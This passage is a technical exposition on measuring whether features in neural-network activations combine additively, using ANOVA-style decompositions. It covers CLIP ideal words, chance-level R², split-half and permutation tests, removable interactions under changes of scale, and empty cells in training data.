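The score of 0.8 for encoder Q, whose third number jumped at the red cube, was such an additive share. Fractions are also more reliable than raw lengths for comparing layers. In the language models that Arora and colleagues studied, activations grew much longer with depth, mostly because the mean grew, so a longer interaction vector in a late layer did not necessarily account for a larger fraction of the variation.

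### An identity that holds for any network

The four steps don't require the network to be linear or its features to add. The interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the other terms from the activation, so the terms sum to the activation for every network and every set of inputs, even if the activations are random. Only the prediction that the interaction will be zero or small relies on the linear representation hypothesis.

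The split also gives each colour its own vector instead of treating colours as numbers, so a main effect can follow a curve. The reverse R² of Kutluozen and colleagues could not capture a curved effect.

Requiring every term to average to zero over each of its own factors makes the split unique, and the averaging steps meet this condition automatically. Without this rule, a researcher could move the whole colour effect into the interaction without changing the sum. Märtens and Yau (2020) ran into this problem in *Neural Decomposition*, where they built the split into a network that compresses and reconstructs data such as gene measurements. Each term was itself a neural network, and the interaction network could absorb variation that a main effect should have explained. Märtens and Yau had to add penalties during training to enforce the zero averages.

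A main effect depends on which values the grid includes. The vector for red describes how red differs from the average of the colours tested, averaged over the shapes tested. Adding green to the grid changes the vector for red but not the difference between red and blue. Adding cones can change both if colour and shape interact.

### Predicting a cell from the others

An R² of 0.75 sounds like a fairly good fit, but the same four vectors do badly when the fit has to predict a cell it hasn't seen. If features add, the blue ball should be the blue cube plus the red ball minus the red cube:

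(2, 0) + (2, 2) − (4, 2) = (0, 0)

The real activation is (0, 4), so the error has length 4. The fitted residual for the same cell, its interaction term in the table, has length 1.

The residual is smaller because the fit included the blue ball. Its activation is part of the grand mean, the average for blue and the average for ball, and it pulls all three towards itself. In a two-by-two grid, an additive model has three free vectors (a baseline, a colour shift and a shape shift) to fit four cells. Fitting all four spreads the misfit evenly, a quarter to each cell, whereas holding out one cell puts all of it there, so the held-out test is stricter. For m colours and n shapes, the ratio of held-out error to fitted residual is mn / ((m − 1)(n − 1)). It falls from 4 in a two-by-two grid to 16/9 in a four-by-four grid and about 1.23 in a ten-by-ten grid, so the distinction matters most for small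 designs.

The held-out error also needs a baseline. The average of the other three cells, which ignores colour and shape, misses the blue ball by about 3.8. This error is smaller than the additive prediction's, and the same is true when any of the other three cells is held out instead. The additive share can therefore be 0.75 even when the additive model predicts new combinations worse than this average does. In a grid this small, even unrelated vectors tend to get a high R².

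### Ideal words

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, applied this split to CLIP. They crossed attributes with objects in captions such as "an image of a green house" and embedded every caption with CLIP's text encoder. The "ideal word" for green is the average embedding of all the captions containing green minus the average of all the embeddings, which is the main effect of green. It differs from CLIP's embedding of the word "green" by itself. Trager and colleagues proved that the grand mean plus the ideal words gives the closest additive approximation to the embeddings, in the least-squares sense.

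They first used ideal words to label pictures. The MIT-States dataset has 245 objects and 115 adjectives, so the usual method compares each picture with 28,175 captions. Ideal words need only 360 vectors, one for each object and adjective. They identified the full pair of labels with 11.5% accuracy, compared with 7.7% for the full captions and 10.0% for separate captions such as "image of a house". On a dataset of shoes, ideal words scored 10.8%, below the full captions (12.4%) but above the separate ones (8.4%).

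A second use was removing unwanted associations. CLIP often mislabels water birds photographed on land and land birds photographed on water. Averaging each bird's caption vectors over backgrounds produced label vectors that raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 45.3% to 64.6%. In a hair-colour task, the same approach raised accuracy for the worst group from 72.8% to 83.9% but lowered average accuracy by about two points.

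Trager and colleagues also searched for photographs of a particular garment. They took the text embedding of a caption about "a shirt", subtracted the average embedding of shirt photographs, and added the average embedding of five photographs of the target shirt. This method scored 37.0 on a ranking measure that reaches 100 when the right photograph always comes first. The caption alone scored 17.6, and an earlier method that trained a new word for each garment scored 28.4.

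These results are weaker evidence of addition than they may seem. Suppose the colour that best fits a picture is the same whichever object the caption names, and the best object is the same for every colour. Trager and colleagues proved that replacing the embeddings with their additive approximations then leaves the chosen label unchanged, however large the interactions are. Exact addition is a much stronger condition. When the picture embeddings span the whole space, it holds if and only if the factors are independent given any picture, under the probabilities CLIP assigns.

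The phrase "green house" is an example of a failure. When Trager and colleagues gave it to the image generator Stable Diffusion, the model drew greenhouses. They then computed an ideal word for green from five colours and four objects, added it to the ideal word for house, and got green-coloured houses. When they instead computed the vector for green from "green house" alone and amplified it, the pictures looked more like greenhouses.

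Two captions that share a word give the encoder partly identical input, and Trager and colleagues found that even an untrained text encoder produced roughly additive embeddings for such captions. For king, queen, man, woman, boy and girl, which share no words, only the trained encoder showed this pattern. A high additive share on captions therefore needs to be compared with the share from an untrained encoder.

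### Position and content

The same averages can split a single picture's activations. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), which used 5,000 photographs, treats the patch's position as one factor and the picture as the other. It adapts a method that Song and Zhong (2023) developed for language models in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. The position effect is the average token at a given position, minus the average over all positions. The rest of the token counts as content.

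In this version, content contains both the main effect of the picture and the interaction between picture and position, so the split cannot show whether position and content add. A researcher could separate the main effect from the interaction by averaging each picture's tokens over positions and subtracting that average too.

As a check, the study trained linear probes to identify a token's position from its content part, and they did no better than chance. The subtraction nearly guarantees this result, because it gives the content part the same average at every position, and linear probes rely on differences between those averages. A nonlinear probe could still succeed if, for example, content varied more at the centre of a picture than at its edges.

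The position effects are an example of a main effect that isn't a single direction. In DINOv2, they formed a sheet that kept the two-dimensional layout of the patches through all twelve layers. In a transformer trained on labelled images, the sheet had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5.

The study also reports "content–position interactions" in attention. Transformers compute how strongly one token attends to another from a product of the two tokens' vectors. A content–position interaction is the part of that product that pairs one token's content with the other's position. It differs from an interaction within a single token's vector, and can be large even when position and content add perfectly within each token.

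### Measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already faced this problem, because many neurons in higher brain areas respond to several properties of a task at once. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) starts with the averages of functional ANOVA, applied to the firing rates of hundreds of neurons. For each term, such as the effect of the stimulus, the method projects the full activity onto a set of decoder axes, then uses a set of encoder axes to map the result back to firing rates. It chooses both sets to make this reconstruction as close as possible to the term. A few axes per term are enough to plot the data.

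An example from Kobak and colleagues shows that whether an effect is an interaction depends on the choice of factors. Monkeys saw a square in one location and then a second square in either the same or the opposite location. When the factors were the first location and whether the two locations matched, the data had strong interaction components. Kobak and colleagues call these "stimulus components in disguise", because the two factors together determine where the second square appeared. If the factors had been the two locations, the same activity would have been a main effect. The same applies to pictures of two objects, each red or blue. The colour of the right-hand object is an interaction if the factors are the colour of the left-hand object and whether the colours match.

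*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced two measures that are computed for one factor at a time. The parallelism score measures whether changing one factor moves the activation in the same direction in different contexts. It is the cosine of the angle between the shifts. In the two-by-two example, going from blue to red moves the cube by (2, 2) and the ball by (2, −2). These shifts are perpendicular, so the score for color is 0. The score for shape is 0.45. By these scores, the activations look much less additive than the R² of 0.75 suggests.

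The score ignores the lengths of the shifts, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) count as perfectly parallel even though their interaction contrast is (2, 0). Checking both factors mostly fixes this. A lemma that Trager and colleagues proved for another purpose implies that if the shifts are parallel for both factors, the four points form a parallelogram unless they all lie on one line.

The score also depends on how conditions are paired. Bernardi and colleagues had no fixed pairing, so they tried every pairing, reported the highest score, and compared it with scores from shuffled data. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) uses the pairing that a crossed design supplies, holding all the other factors fixed. This fixed pairing suits a test of addition better, because picking the best of many pairings raises the score.

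The other measure, cross-condition generalisation performance, is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell red from blue on some shapes and tested on the rest. In the example, a classifier trained on cubes puts its boundary where the two numbers sum to 4. Both balls lie on that line, so the classifier can't separate them. A classifier trained on balls labels both cubes red. Accuracy is at chance either way, although a probe trained on all four cells separates the colours perfectly. Larger designs can be split in more ways. With four conditions on each side, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) trains on three from each side, tests on the remaining pair, and averages over all 16 choices of that pair.

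Real data can show the same gap. In Bernardi and colleagues' experiment, monkeys worked under two sets of rules that switched without warning. Just after an image appeared, a decoder trained on all conditions identified the rules in force from activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy. On conditions left out of training, decoding was at chance. The team also trained a small image network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and ordinary probes decoded nearly all of these divisions almost perfectly from the last hidden layer. The probes generalised to new digits better than chance only for the two divisions that the network had learned to report.

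Scores well below chance are also informative. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier learned to distinguish left from right using neural activity related to a player's own position in a chasing game. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the player was chasing and 0.32 on that of the prey the player was ignoring. The second score suggests that the brain activity still encoded left and right, but along a reversed axis. In functional ANOVA, this reversal would appear as a large interaction.

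Factors can pass the generalisation test without adding exactly. Bernardi and colleagues showed that moving the corners of a square out of line can leave generalisation high for both factors while making "one or the other, but not both" linearly readable, which is impossible if the factors add exactly.

### What R² hides

An interaction can matter more than anything else in an activation even when the additive share is high. In an activation of three numbers, the first might be 10 for red and −10 for blue, the second 10 for cubes and −10 for balls, and the third 1 for red cubes and blue balls and −1 for the other two. R² is then 200/201, or about 0.995. But if the task is to separate red cubes and blue balls from the rest, only the third number is useful to a linear readout. Interactions contained the answer in the calendar problems that Arora and colleagues gave to language models. In one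 of Kobak and colleagues' datasets, rats smelled an odour and chose the left or right water port, and only the combination of odour and choice determined whether they got a reward. The interaction was the largest of the effects that differed between conditions.

Adding an unrelated factor can raise R² without making colour and shape any more additive. Suppose the researcher renders the four objects from the worked example on both the left and the right, and position shifts every activation by a vector of length 4, in opposite directions for left and right. R² rises from 0.75 to 0.95, although the interaction between colour and shape doesn't change. Such a factor can be large. In Kobak and colleagues' data, between 65% and 90% of the variance that wasn't noise followed the time course of a trial, regardless of the stimulus or decision. A fairer summary of whether colour and shape add compares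 their interaction with only their own two main effects.

R² also averages over cells. Trager and colleagues found that sets of phrases including idioms such as "big apple" and "cold shoulder" fitted an additive model less well than ordinary phrases did. In a large grid, one such idiom would barely change R², so the residuals in individual cells are worth checking.

R² does not measure how much two feature directions overlap. In the worked example, the main effects of red, (1, 0), and cube, (1, −1), are 45 degrees apart. The colour and shape effects are still orthogonal in the ANOVA sense, because their inner products in the four cells are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average to zero.

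Colour and shape effects can overlap completely without interacting. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number: 0 for a blue ball, 1 for a red ball, 2 for a blue cube and 3 for a red cube. The contrast is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 and R² is 1. Yet no linear probe can separate red from blue, and a colour classifier trained on balls labels both cubes red. Poor cross-condition generalisation therefore does not prove an interaction. Overlap can also be partial. In the brain data, Kobak and colleagues found that 38 of 277 pairs of encoder axes for different terms (14%) were clearly not perpendicular. In an image model, such overlap would mean that adding the vector for red also shifts a shape probe's output, even if red adds the same vector to every object.

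## Telling a real interaction from noise and from choice of scale

An interaction is what remains after subtracting the grand mean and the main effects, so it also includes accidental effects. If the red cube pictures are slightly darker than the others, the encoder's response to the darkness becomes part of the interaction between red and cube. The choice of scale can also produce an interaction.

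### The additive share of pure noise

Suppose an encoder ignores colour and shape, so that the average activation in each cell is just an independent random vector. The additive share, R², is still well above zero. In a grid of a colours and b shapes, the ab averages can differ from the grand mean in ab − 1 independent ways. Of these, a − 1 belong to the colour effect, b − 1 to the shape effect and the other (a − 1)(b − 1) to the interaction. Noise spreads evenly over all of them on average, so the expected additive share is

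(a + b − 2) / (ab − 1).

| Grid | Expected additive share of noise |
|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.40 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.18 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.095 |
| 2 × 50 | 0.51 |

When one factor has only two levels, the chance level stays above one half no matter how many levels the other has, so lowering it requires more levels of both factors.

The two-by-two example with an R² of 0.75 was therefore barely better than chance. With activations of only two numbers, normally distributed noise gives an R² of 0.75 or more 44% of the time. R² varies less with longer activations, and with 768 independent numbers of equal variance, noise would almost always give an R² between 0.63 and 0.71. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their R² values spread more widely.

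A simple correction is adjusted R², (R² − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect addition. With a chance level of 2/3, it turns 0.75 into 0.25. A score near 0 can come from noise or from an encoder that reliably gives every coloured shape its own unrelated vector. Only replicates can distinguish the two cases.

Noise pulls the additive share towards the chance level, which makes additive encoders look less additive than they are. For example, suppose colour and shape add exactly in a 4 × 4 grid, and pictures from the same cell vary as much as the true cell averages do. With one picture per cell, about 29% of the variance between cells will look like interaction. With 20 independent pictures per cell, this falls to about 2.7%.

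### Split halves

Replicates also make it possible to remove this bias. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the observations in each cell in half, decomposed each half separately, and estimated the size of each term from the dot product of its two estimates.

To see why this works, let γ be the true interaction vector for a cell, and let the two halves give γ + ε₁ and γ + ε₂, where the ε's are errors. The squared length of the first estimate is

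|γ|² + 2γ·ε₁ + |ε₁|²,

and its last term is always positive, so the estimate is too large on average. The dot product of the two estimates is

|γ|² + γ·ε₁ + γ·ε₂ + ε₁·ε₂.

If the errors are independent and average zero, every term after |γ|² averages zero. Suppose the true interaction is zero and the two halves of the data give estimates of (0.3, −0.2) and (−0.1, −0.25). The first estimate has a squared length of 0.13, while the dot product of the two is 0.02. Adding the dot products over all cells gives the size of the interaction. The sizes of the main effects are computed the same way, and dividing each size by the total gives its share.

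Houghton and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial vectors with known components. With 24 observations per cell and at least 768 dimensions, it typically returned 0.1007 for a true interaction share of 0.100. The estimate hardly changed even when the noise variance was fifty times the variance between cells. Individual estimates are less reliable when there are few replicates. When there was no true interaction, one run in twenty gave a share above 0.064 with ten observations per cell, and above 0.008 with 100.

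For image data, the two halves should have different backgrounds. If a wooden floor changes how the encoder represents red cubes in particular, and both halves include that floor, its effect will remain in the dot product and be counted as an interaction between colour and shape. The errors cancel even if the halves differ in size, so one half can have two backgrounds and the other three.

### Small interactions are normal

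Houghton and colleagues next trained small networks on artificial languages in which the probability of the next word depended on a word form, its grammatical class and its context. In some of these languages, the contributions of form and class simply added before being converted into probabilities. Networks with ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero, still formed an interaction between form and class in their hidden layer. Its median share was only 0.0056 at the widest layer, but the confidence interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. Linear networks cannot form such an interaction, because a weighted sum of additive inputs is additive.

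Every modern image encoder is nonlinear, so an interaction of exactly zero would be surprising. With enough images, a test will detect some departure from addition in almost any encoder, so it is more useful to measure how large the departure is than to test whether one exists.

The same study compared the noun and verb uses of 78 English words, such as "walk", in six language models. At the last layer, the interaction between word and class had a share of 0.10 to 0.25, at least 17 times the share in the small ReLU networks. But if every word had unrelated vectors for its noun and verb uses, the share in a 78-by-2 grid would be about 0.50, so these models were a fifth to half of the way from perfect addition to no additive structure.

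### Testing against replicates and shuffles

An F-test compares the interaction with the scatter among replicates. With n pictures per cell, the researcher divides the interaction's sum of squares by (a − 1)(b − 1) and the within-cell sum of squares by ab(n − 1). F is the ratio of the first result to the second, and it should be close to 1 if there is no interaction.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, used this test on a language model, OLMo-3-7B. The two factors were the fact, such as the capital of France, with 230 levels, and the task, such as completing a sentence, answering an open question or picking from several options. Ten rewordings of each prompt served as replicates, and the response variable was the log-probability of the correct answer. They argued that if every task drew on the same store of facts, this log-probability should be the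 sum of a fact term and a task term.

The test rejected addition at all 105 training checkpoints, with p-values near zero. In the final model, the interaction accounted for 23% of the variance and the rewordings for 39%, which makes F about 6.7. Noise alone would have produced an interaction share of about 3.5%, so most of the 23% is real. The p-value was also near zero at an early checkpoint where the interaction's share was only 4%. With more than ten thousand observations, the p-value is a very poor measure of the interaction's size.

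Some of the interaction may come from the wording of the prompts rather than from individual facts. Elhelo and colleagues used five kinds of fact and wrote separate prompts for each kind. If the multiple-choice prompts about capitals were clearer than those about musical instruments, the difference would appear as an interaction between fact and task.

The standard F-test is designed for a single number, but activations contain hundreds of correlated numbers, which a permutation test handles more easily. The researcher computes the size of the interaction, shuffles the data many times in a way that would make no difference if the features added, and counts how often the shuffled data give an interaction at least as large.

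Shuffling the cell labels is the wrong test for an interaction because it also destroys the main effects. It tests whether colour and shape matter at all, and the average additive share it produces equals the chance level in the formula above. A better procedure fits the additive model, shuffles the pictures' deviations from it, adds them back to the additive predictions and repeats the decomposition. If every cell uses the same backgrounds and lighting, the procedure should shuffle deviations only among pictures with the same background and lighting.

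Houghton and colleagues removed each word's average activation and the direction that generally separates nouns from verbs. In the language model Pythia 1.4B, probes could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the noun and verb labels within each word, which preserved part of the structure. The difference between a word's two uses therefore varies from word to word. Some of this variation comes from the surrounding text, since a linear prediction from the preceding context accounted for about a fifth of the interaction in this model.

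A permutation test with B shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). For the 36 contrasts in a 4 × 4 grid, the simplest correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of at most 0.05/36, so the test needs at least 719 shuffles. Running them takes little time once the activations are stored.

### Replication in a second model

All these tests concern one trained network, and another network trained the same way on different data might have different interactions. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) developed a test for this called LENS, which applies to models that predict a single number from tabular data. They train two models on separate parts of the data and, for each pair of inputs, compute a table of interaction terms from each model. They then multiply the two tables cell by cell, average the products and divide by the mean square of the first table. The result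 is 1 if the second model fully reproduces the pattern and 0 if it reproduces none of it.

On French car insurance claims, the strongest interaction in the first model was between the vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between the vehicle's age and the region ranked fifth of 36, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it.

The reasoning is the same as for split halves, except that the errors now come from training. Errors that both models share do not cancel, and these can include small interactions produced by the learning method, as in Houghton and colleagues' ReLU networks. Gao and Sun therefore also require the reproduced interaction to be at least 2% as large as the spread of the model's predictions. On simulated data with no interactions, their procedure kept an average of 403 of 1,225 pairs for neural networks without this minimum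 and none with it.

Few researchers can afford to train CLIP twice, but they can compare published encoders that differ only in their random starting point or training data. The coordinates of two such encoders' activations don't correspond, so a dot product between vectors from different encoders is meaningless. Researchers can instead compute the dot products between cells' interaction vectors within each encoder and compare those across encoders, since they don't depend on the choice of axes.

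Gao and Sun also proved that a share and an absolute size can rank interactions in opposite orders. Let four inputs each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model compute

10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄,

where ε is tiny. The interaction of x₁ and x₂ has a variance of 1, but the main effect of x₁ has a variance of 100, so the interaction's share is 1/101. The interaction of x₃ and x₄ has a variance of only ε², but these inputs have no main effects, so its share is 1. On twelve test functions, ranking pairs by absolute size put 88% of the true interactions in the top 15, while ranking by share put only 48% there.

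Elhelo and colleagues' results show the same problem over time, since a rising share does not by itself mean that an interaction is growing. The interaction's share rose from 4% early in training to 23% at the end, but the task effect's share fell from 84% to 3%. Relative to the fact effect, the interaction shrank from slightly larger to about two thirds as large.

### Untrained networks and raw pixels

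A high additive share can come from the images themselves, because raw pixels can look largely additive before any network has processed them. Suppose one image shows a cube and another shows a sphere of similar size in the same place on a plain background. Turning either object from grey to red changes the pixels in the area they share in nearly the same way. The interaction is confined to the edges, where one object covers the background and the other doesn't.

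Two useful baselines are the additive share of the pixels and that of an untrained encoder with the same architecture but random weights. The researcher runs the same pictures through the untrained encoder and analyses the same layer in the same way. This requires several untrained copies, because random weights differ between draws. Comparing shares is better than comparing lengths, because the overall size of an untrained network's activations depends on an arbitrary choice of starting weights.

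If the trained and untrained encoders have similar shares, the pictures and the architecture are enough to explain the result. If training raises the share, it has made the features more additive. If training lowers the share, it has added interactions, perhaps because some combinations have meanings of their own. Shuffled labels cannot replace this baseline because they give the share expected for unrelated vectors, which is usually much lower than the share of an untrained network on similar-looking pictures.

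### When a few directions dominate

R² weights each direction in activation space by its variance, so a single high-variance direction can determine the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found language models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Vision transformers also have some patches with unusually large activations.

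The same can happen with additive shares. In a 4 × 4 grid, if one direction carries 99% of the variance between cells and adds perfectly, while everything else is at the chance level of 0.40, the overall R² is 0.994.

A direct solution is to remove the dominant direction and report its additive share separately. Another is whitening, which rotates and rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance. A milder version divides each number in the activation by its standard deviation. Houghton and colleagues found that this hardly changed the interaction share. In Pythia 1.4B, that share was 0.242 with rescaling and 0.238 without. The share of the class effect changed more, from 0.124 to 0.086. A direction that varies greatly across all inputs may vary little between the cells of a particular grid, so it is worth checking its variance between cells before correcting for it.

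Whitening can make the additive share meaningless in a small grid. The averages of 16 cells can vary in at most 15 directions, and with any noise they will usually vary in all 15. Whitening based on these averages then gives all 15 directions the same variance, so the additive share is exactly 6/15, or 0.40, whatever the encoder does. The researcher should instead estimate the whitening from a large separate set of pictures and leave out the directions with very little variance, which are mostly noise.

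Whitening changes the share of an interaction but can't create or remove one, because it is a linear map and a contrast of zero stays zero. Nonlinear changes of scale can create or remove interactions.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Psychologists have argued about this since at least the 1970s. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The initial speed and the increase add when the outcome is measured as speed but interact when it is measured as travel time.

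Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a hypothetical memory experiment in which the percentage of correct answers falls faster over time in one condition than in another. This percentage is only an indirect measure of how much information remains in memory. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating the two. With two of the curves, the interaction also appeared in the amount of information. With the third it disappeared, and with the fourth it reversed.

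An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it zero. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for the label "toy brick":

| Picture | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey sphere | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| red sphere | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| grey cube | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| red cube | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| **Interaction contrast** | **0** | **0.28** | **−0.46** |

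The four predictions are the same in every column, but red and cube add in the first, reinforce each other in the second and weaken each other in the third. Adding 4 to every log-odds value would change the contrast in probability from 0.28 to −0.28.

Loftus pointed out that crossover interactions persist under every order-preserving change of scale. In a crossover, the order of one factor's levels depends on the other factor, as when red raises the score of a cube but lowers the score of a sphere. In a two-by-two grid, each main effect, like the interaction contrast, is the sum of two cells minus the sum of the other two. The interaction is a crossover only if it is larger than at least one of the main effects. In the probability column, both main effects are 0.48 and the interaction is 0.28, so an order-preserving change of scale can remove it.

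By the same logic, if a main effect is the smallest of the three effects, a change of scale can remove it instead of the interaction. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, concluded that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. This is too strict when there is an independent reason to prefer one scale. If a later part of the system uses log-odds, an interaction in log-odds matters even if it disappears in probabilities.

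Noise can make a removable interaction look like a crossover, or hide a real one. Dunn and Anderson (2024) presented a statistical test of whether an interaction is removable in *The monotonic linear model*. Searching for a scale that removes the interaction and then running an ordinary test on the transformed data is not a substitute, because the search uses some of the evidence that the test needs. Birnbaum (1982) criticised a procedure that fitted a separate transformation to each replicate and then analysed the results without accounting for the fitting.

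Replacing the scores with ranks doesn't avoid the problem either. In *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, Tsandilas and Casiez examined a popular method that ranks the data after subtracting the other effects. In one example, they simulated task times with no interaction. Analyzing the logarithms, the right scale for these data, gave a p-value of 0.10 for the interaction, while the rank method gave 0.0017. In larger simulations, the rank method often produced false interactions when the data were skewed.

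Loftus's rule applies to single numbers, which have an order. Activation vectors have no such order, so researchers have much more freedom to choose a scale. In two or more dimensions, some smooth, reversible map can move any four distinct points to the corners of a parallelogram, so the claim that an encoder's features add on *some* scale is uninformative. Researchers need a reason for the scale they choose, and the best one is usually that the next layer or the final comparison uses the activation in that form.

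### Scaling vectors to length 1

CLIP rescales embeddings to length 1, which usually breaks exact addition. To see by how much in a simple case, let e, a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where e represents what all the pictures share, a represents red and b represents cube.

| Picture | Before rescaling | Length | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey sphere | e | 1 | e |
| red sphere | e + a | √2 | 0.707e + 0.707a |
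| grey cube | e + b | √2 | 0.707e + 0.707b |
| red cube | e + a + b | √3 | 0.577e + 0.577a + 0.577b |

The interaction contrast is zero before rescaling and 0.163e − 0.130a − 0.130b afterwards, with a length of about 0.25. The interaction's sum of squares is a quarter of the contrast's squared length, or 0.0151. The total over the four cells is 0.938, so the interaction share is about 1.6%. Despite this small share, the contrast is about a third as long as the shift it modifies, since turning the grey sphere red moves the rescaled vector by 0.77.

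The size of the effect depends on how much the pictures have in common. If e were three times as long, rescaling would change the four lengths by more similar proportions, and the interaction share would fall to about 0.06%. Subtracting the average embedding after rescaling does not remove the interaction, because a constant cancels out of the contrast.

Rescaling can also hide an interaction. If the original red cube vector were 1.5(e + a + b), its features would not add, but its rescaled vector would be the same as before, so it is best to calculate the contrast both before and after rescaling. The researcher can also fit an additive model to the original embeddings, rescale its predictions to length 1 and decompose them. Any interaction in these rescaled predictions is due to the rescaling alone, so it is a better baseline than zero for the interaction in the real rescaled embeddings.

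### Log-probabilities and probabilities

Elhelo and colleagues analysed their facts and tasks on two scales. The interaction share in the final model was 0.41 when they took the logarithm of the raw probability. It was 0.23 when they corrected the probability for guessing before taking the logarithm, so that chance performance became 0 and certainty stayed at 1.

The difference probably comes from how each scale treats a fact that the model doesn't know. Every probability had 0.0000001 added to it before the logarithm was taken, so the lowest possible value is about −16.1. The table compares a model that is certain of the right answer with one that can only guess.

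| Scale | Drop on four-option questions | Drop on open questions | Reported interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of raw probability | 1.4 | 16.1 | 0.41 |
| Logarithm after correction for guessing | 16.1 | 16.1 | 0.23 |
| Raw probability | 0.75 | 1 | not reported |
| Probability after correction for guessing | 1 | 1 | not reported |

On the first scale, failing to recall a fact lowers the score far more on an open question than on a multiple-choice one. This creates an interaction even if the model recalls the same facts in both tasks. Correcting for guessing removes this difference. Both reported analyses use logarithms, so they don't show whether the interaction would be smaller in plain probabilities. The third row suggests that plain probabilities would distort the comparison less than logarithms.

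Rejecting addition on one scale is therefore weak evidence against a single store of facts. A crossover would be stronger evidence. If the model is better at the capital of France than the capital of Peru on open questions but worse on multiple-choice ones, no order-preserving change of scale can remove the reversal, even with a separate scale for each task. Elhelo and colleagues have other evidence that depends less on scale. They recorded when the model first gave a fact's correct answer an average probability of more than 0.6, after correction for guessing. In 48% of the cases they could test, the model had reached this threshold for a fact in one task and could do a second task in general, but had not yet reached the threshold for that fact in the second task. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar figures.

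### What to report

For the experiment with four colours and four shapes in CLIP, the following would let a reader judge an interaction.

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Effect size | The additive share, using only colour, shape and their interaction, and the length of a typical contrast relative to a typical colour difference |
| Noise | A split-half estimate with a confidence interval, and which details differ between the halves |
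| Chance level | 0.40 for this grid |
| Baseline | The same share for raw pixels and for several untrained copies of the encoder |
| Scale | The layer, any whitening, and results before and after rescaling to length 1 |

With invented numbers, the result might read: "Before rescaling, colour and shape had an additive share of 0.93 (95% interval 0.91 to 0.95), compared with 0.40 by chance, 0.80 for raw pixels and 0.85 for untrained encoders. A typical contrast was 0.6 times as long as the difference between two colours. After rescaling to length 1, the share was 0.92." If colour and shape have main effects of equal size, a share of 0.93 implies a contrast that long. A reader given only the share would probably guess a much smaller interaction.

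## Composite inputs unlike the training data

A statistically significant interaction can still be a poor guide to how an encoder handles ordinary pictures, because some of the composite inputs the researcher chooses may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs on the training data, so its outputs on very different inputs, and any interaction among them, are by-products of that training.

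### One empty cell is enough

The interaction contrast uses all four cells of a two-by-two design. Suppose an encoder's training data include red spheres, grey cubes and grey spheres but no red cubes. Let r be 1 for red and 0 for grey, let c be 1 for a cube and 0 for a sphere, and compare two encoders:

F(r, c) = (r, c, 0)

G(r, c) = (r, c, K·r·c)

The product r·c is zero unless the object is both red and a cube, so F and G give identical activations for every training picture. They therefore have the same training loss, and no test on natural pictures can distinguish them. But the contrast is (0, 0, 0) for F and (0, 0, K) for G, where K can be any number. F is encoder P, which adds perfectly. G is encoder Q when K = 2, and its third number jumps at the red cube.

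A researcher can still render a red cube and measure K. The measurement may be accurate, but the training data did not determine K, which depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the learning method. Real networks extrapolate in fairly regular ways, so K is unlikely to be completely arbitrary. One check is to measure K in several encoders that differ only in their starting weights. If it varies widely, the training data did not determine its value.

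Training on more pictures of the same combinations doesn't fix poor accuracy on new ones. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained an image network from scratch to name two properties of each picture, such as a digit and its colour. In one experiment, each property had three values and each value occurred in only one combination, as if every 1 were red, every 2 green and every 3 blue. A network could identify every training digit from its colour alone. Even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on new ones.

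### Empty cells in web data

Such gaps are common even in very large datasets. Uselis and colleagues tabulated which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, and found that most pairs never appeared. Their examples of plausible combinations that occur rarely or never include "tiny seat" and "melted apple."

The pictures probably cover more combinations than their captions do, since a photograph of a doll's house may show a tiny seat that its caption doesn't mention. But each extra factor splits every cell into several, and the parts of an empty cell are also empty, so adding factors never lowers the share of empty cells.

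It is sometimes possible to test addition without any empty cells. Suppose the training data contain only two shapes for each of four colours. No two-by-two block is complete, but this longer contrast uses only the eight cells that occur:

red cube − red sphere + green sphere − green cone + blue cone − blue cylinder + yellow cylinder − yellow cube

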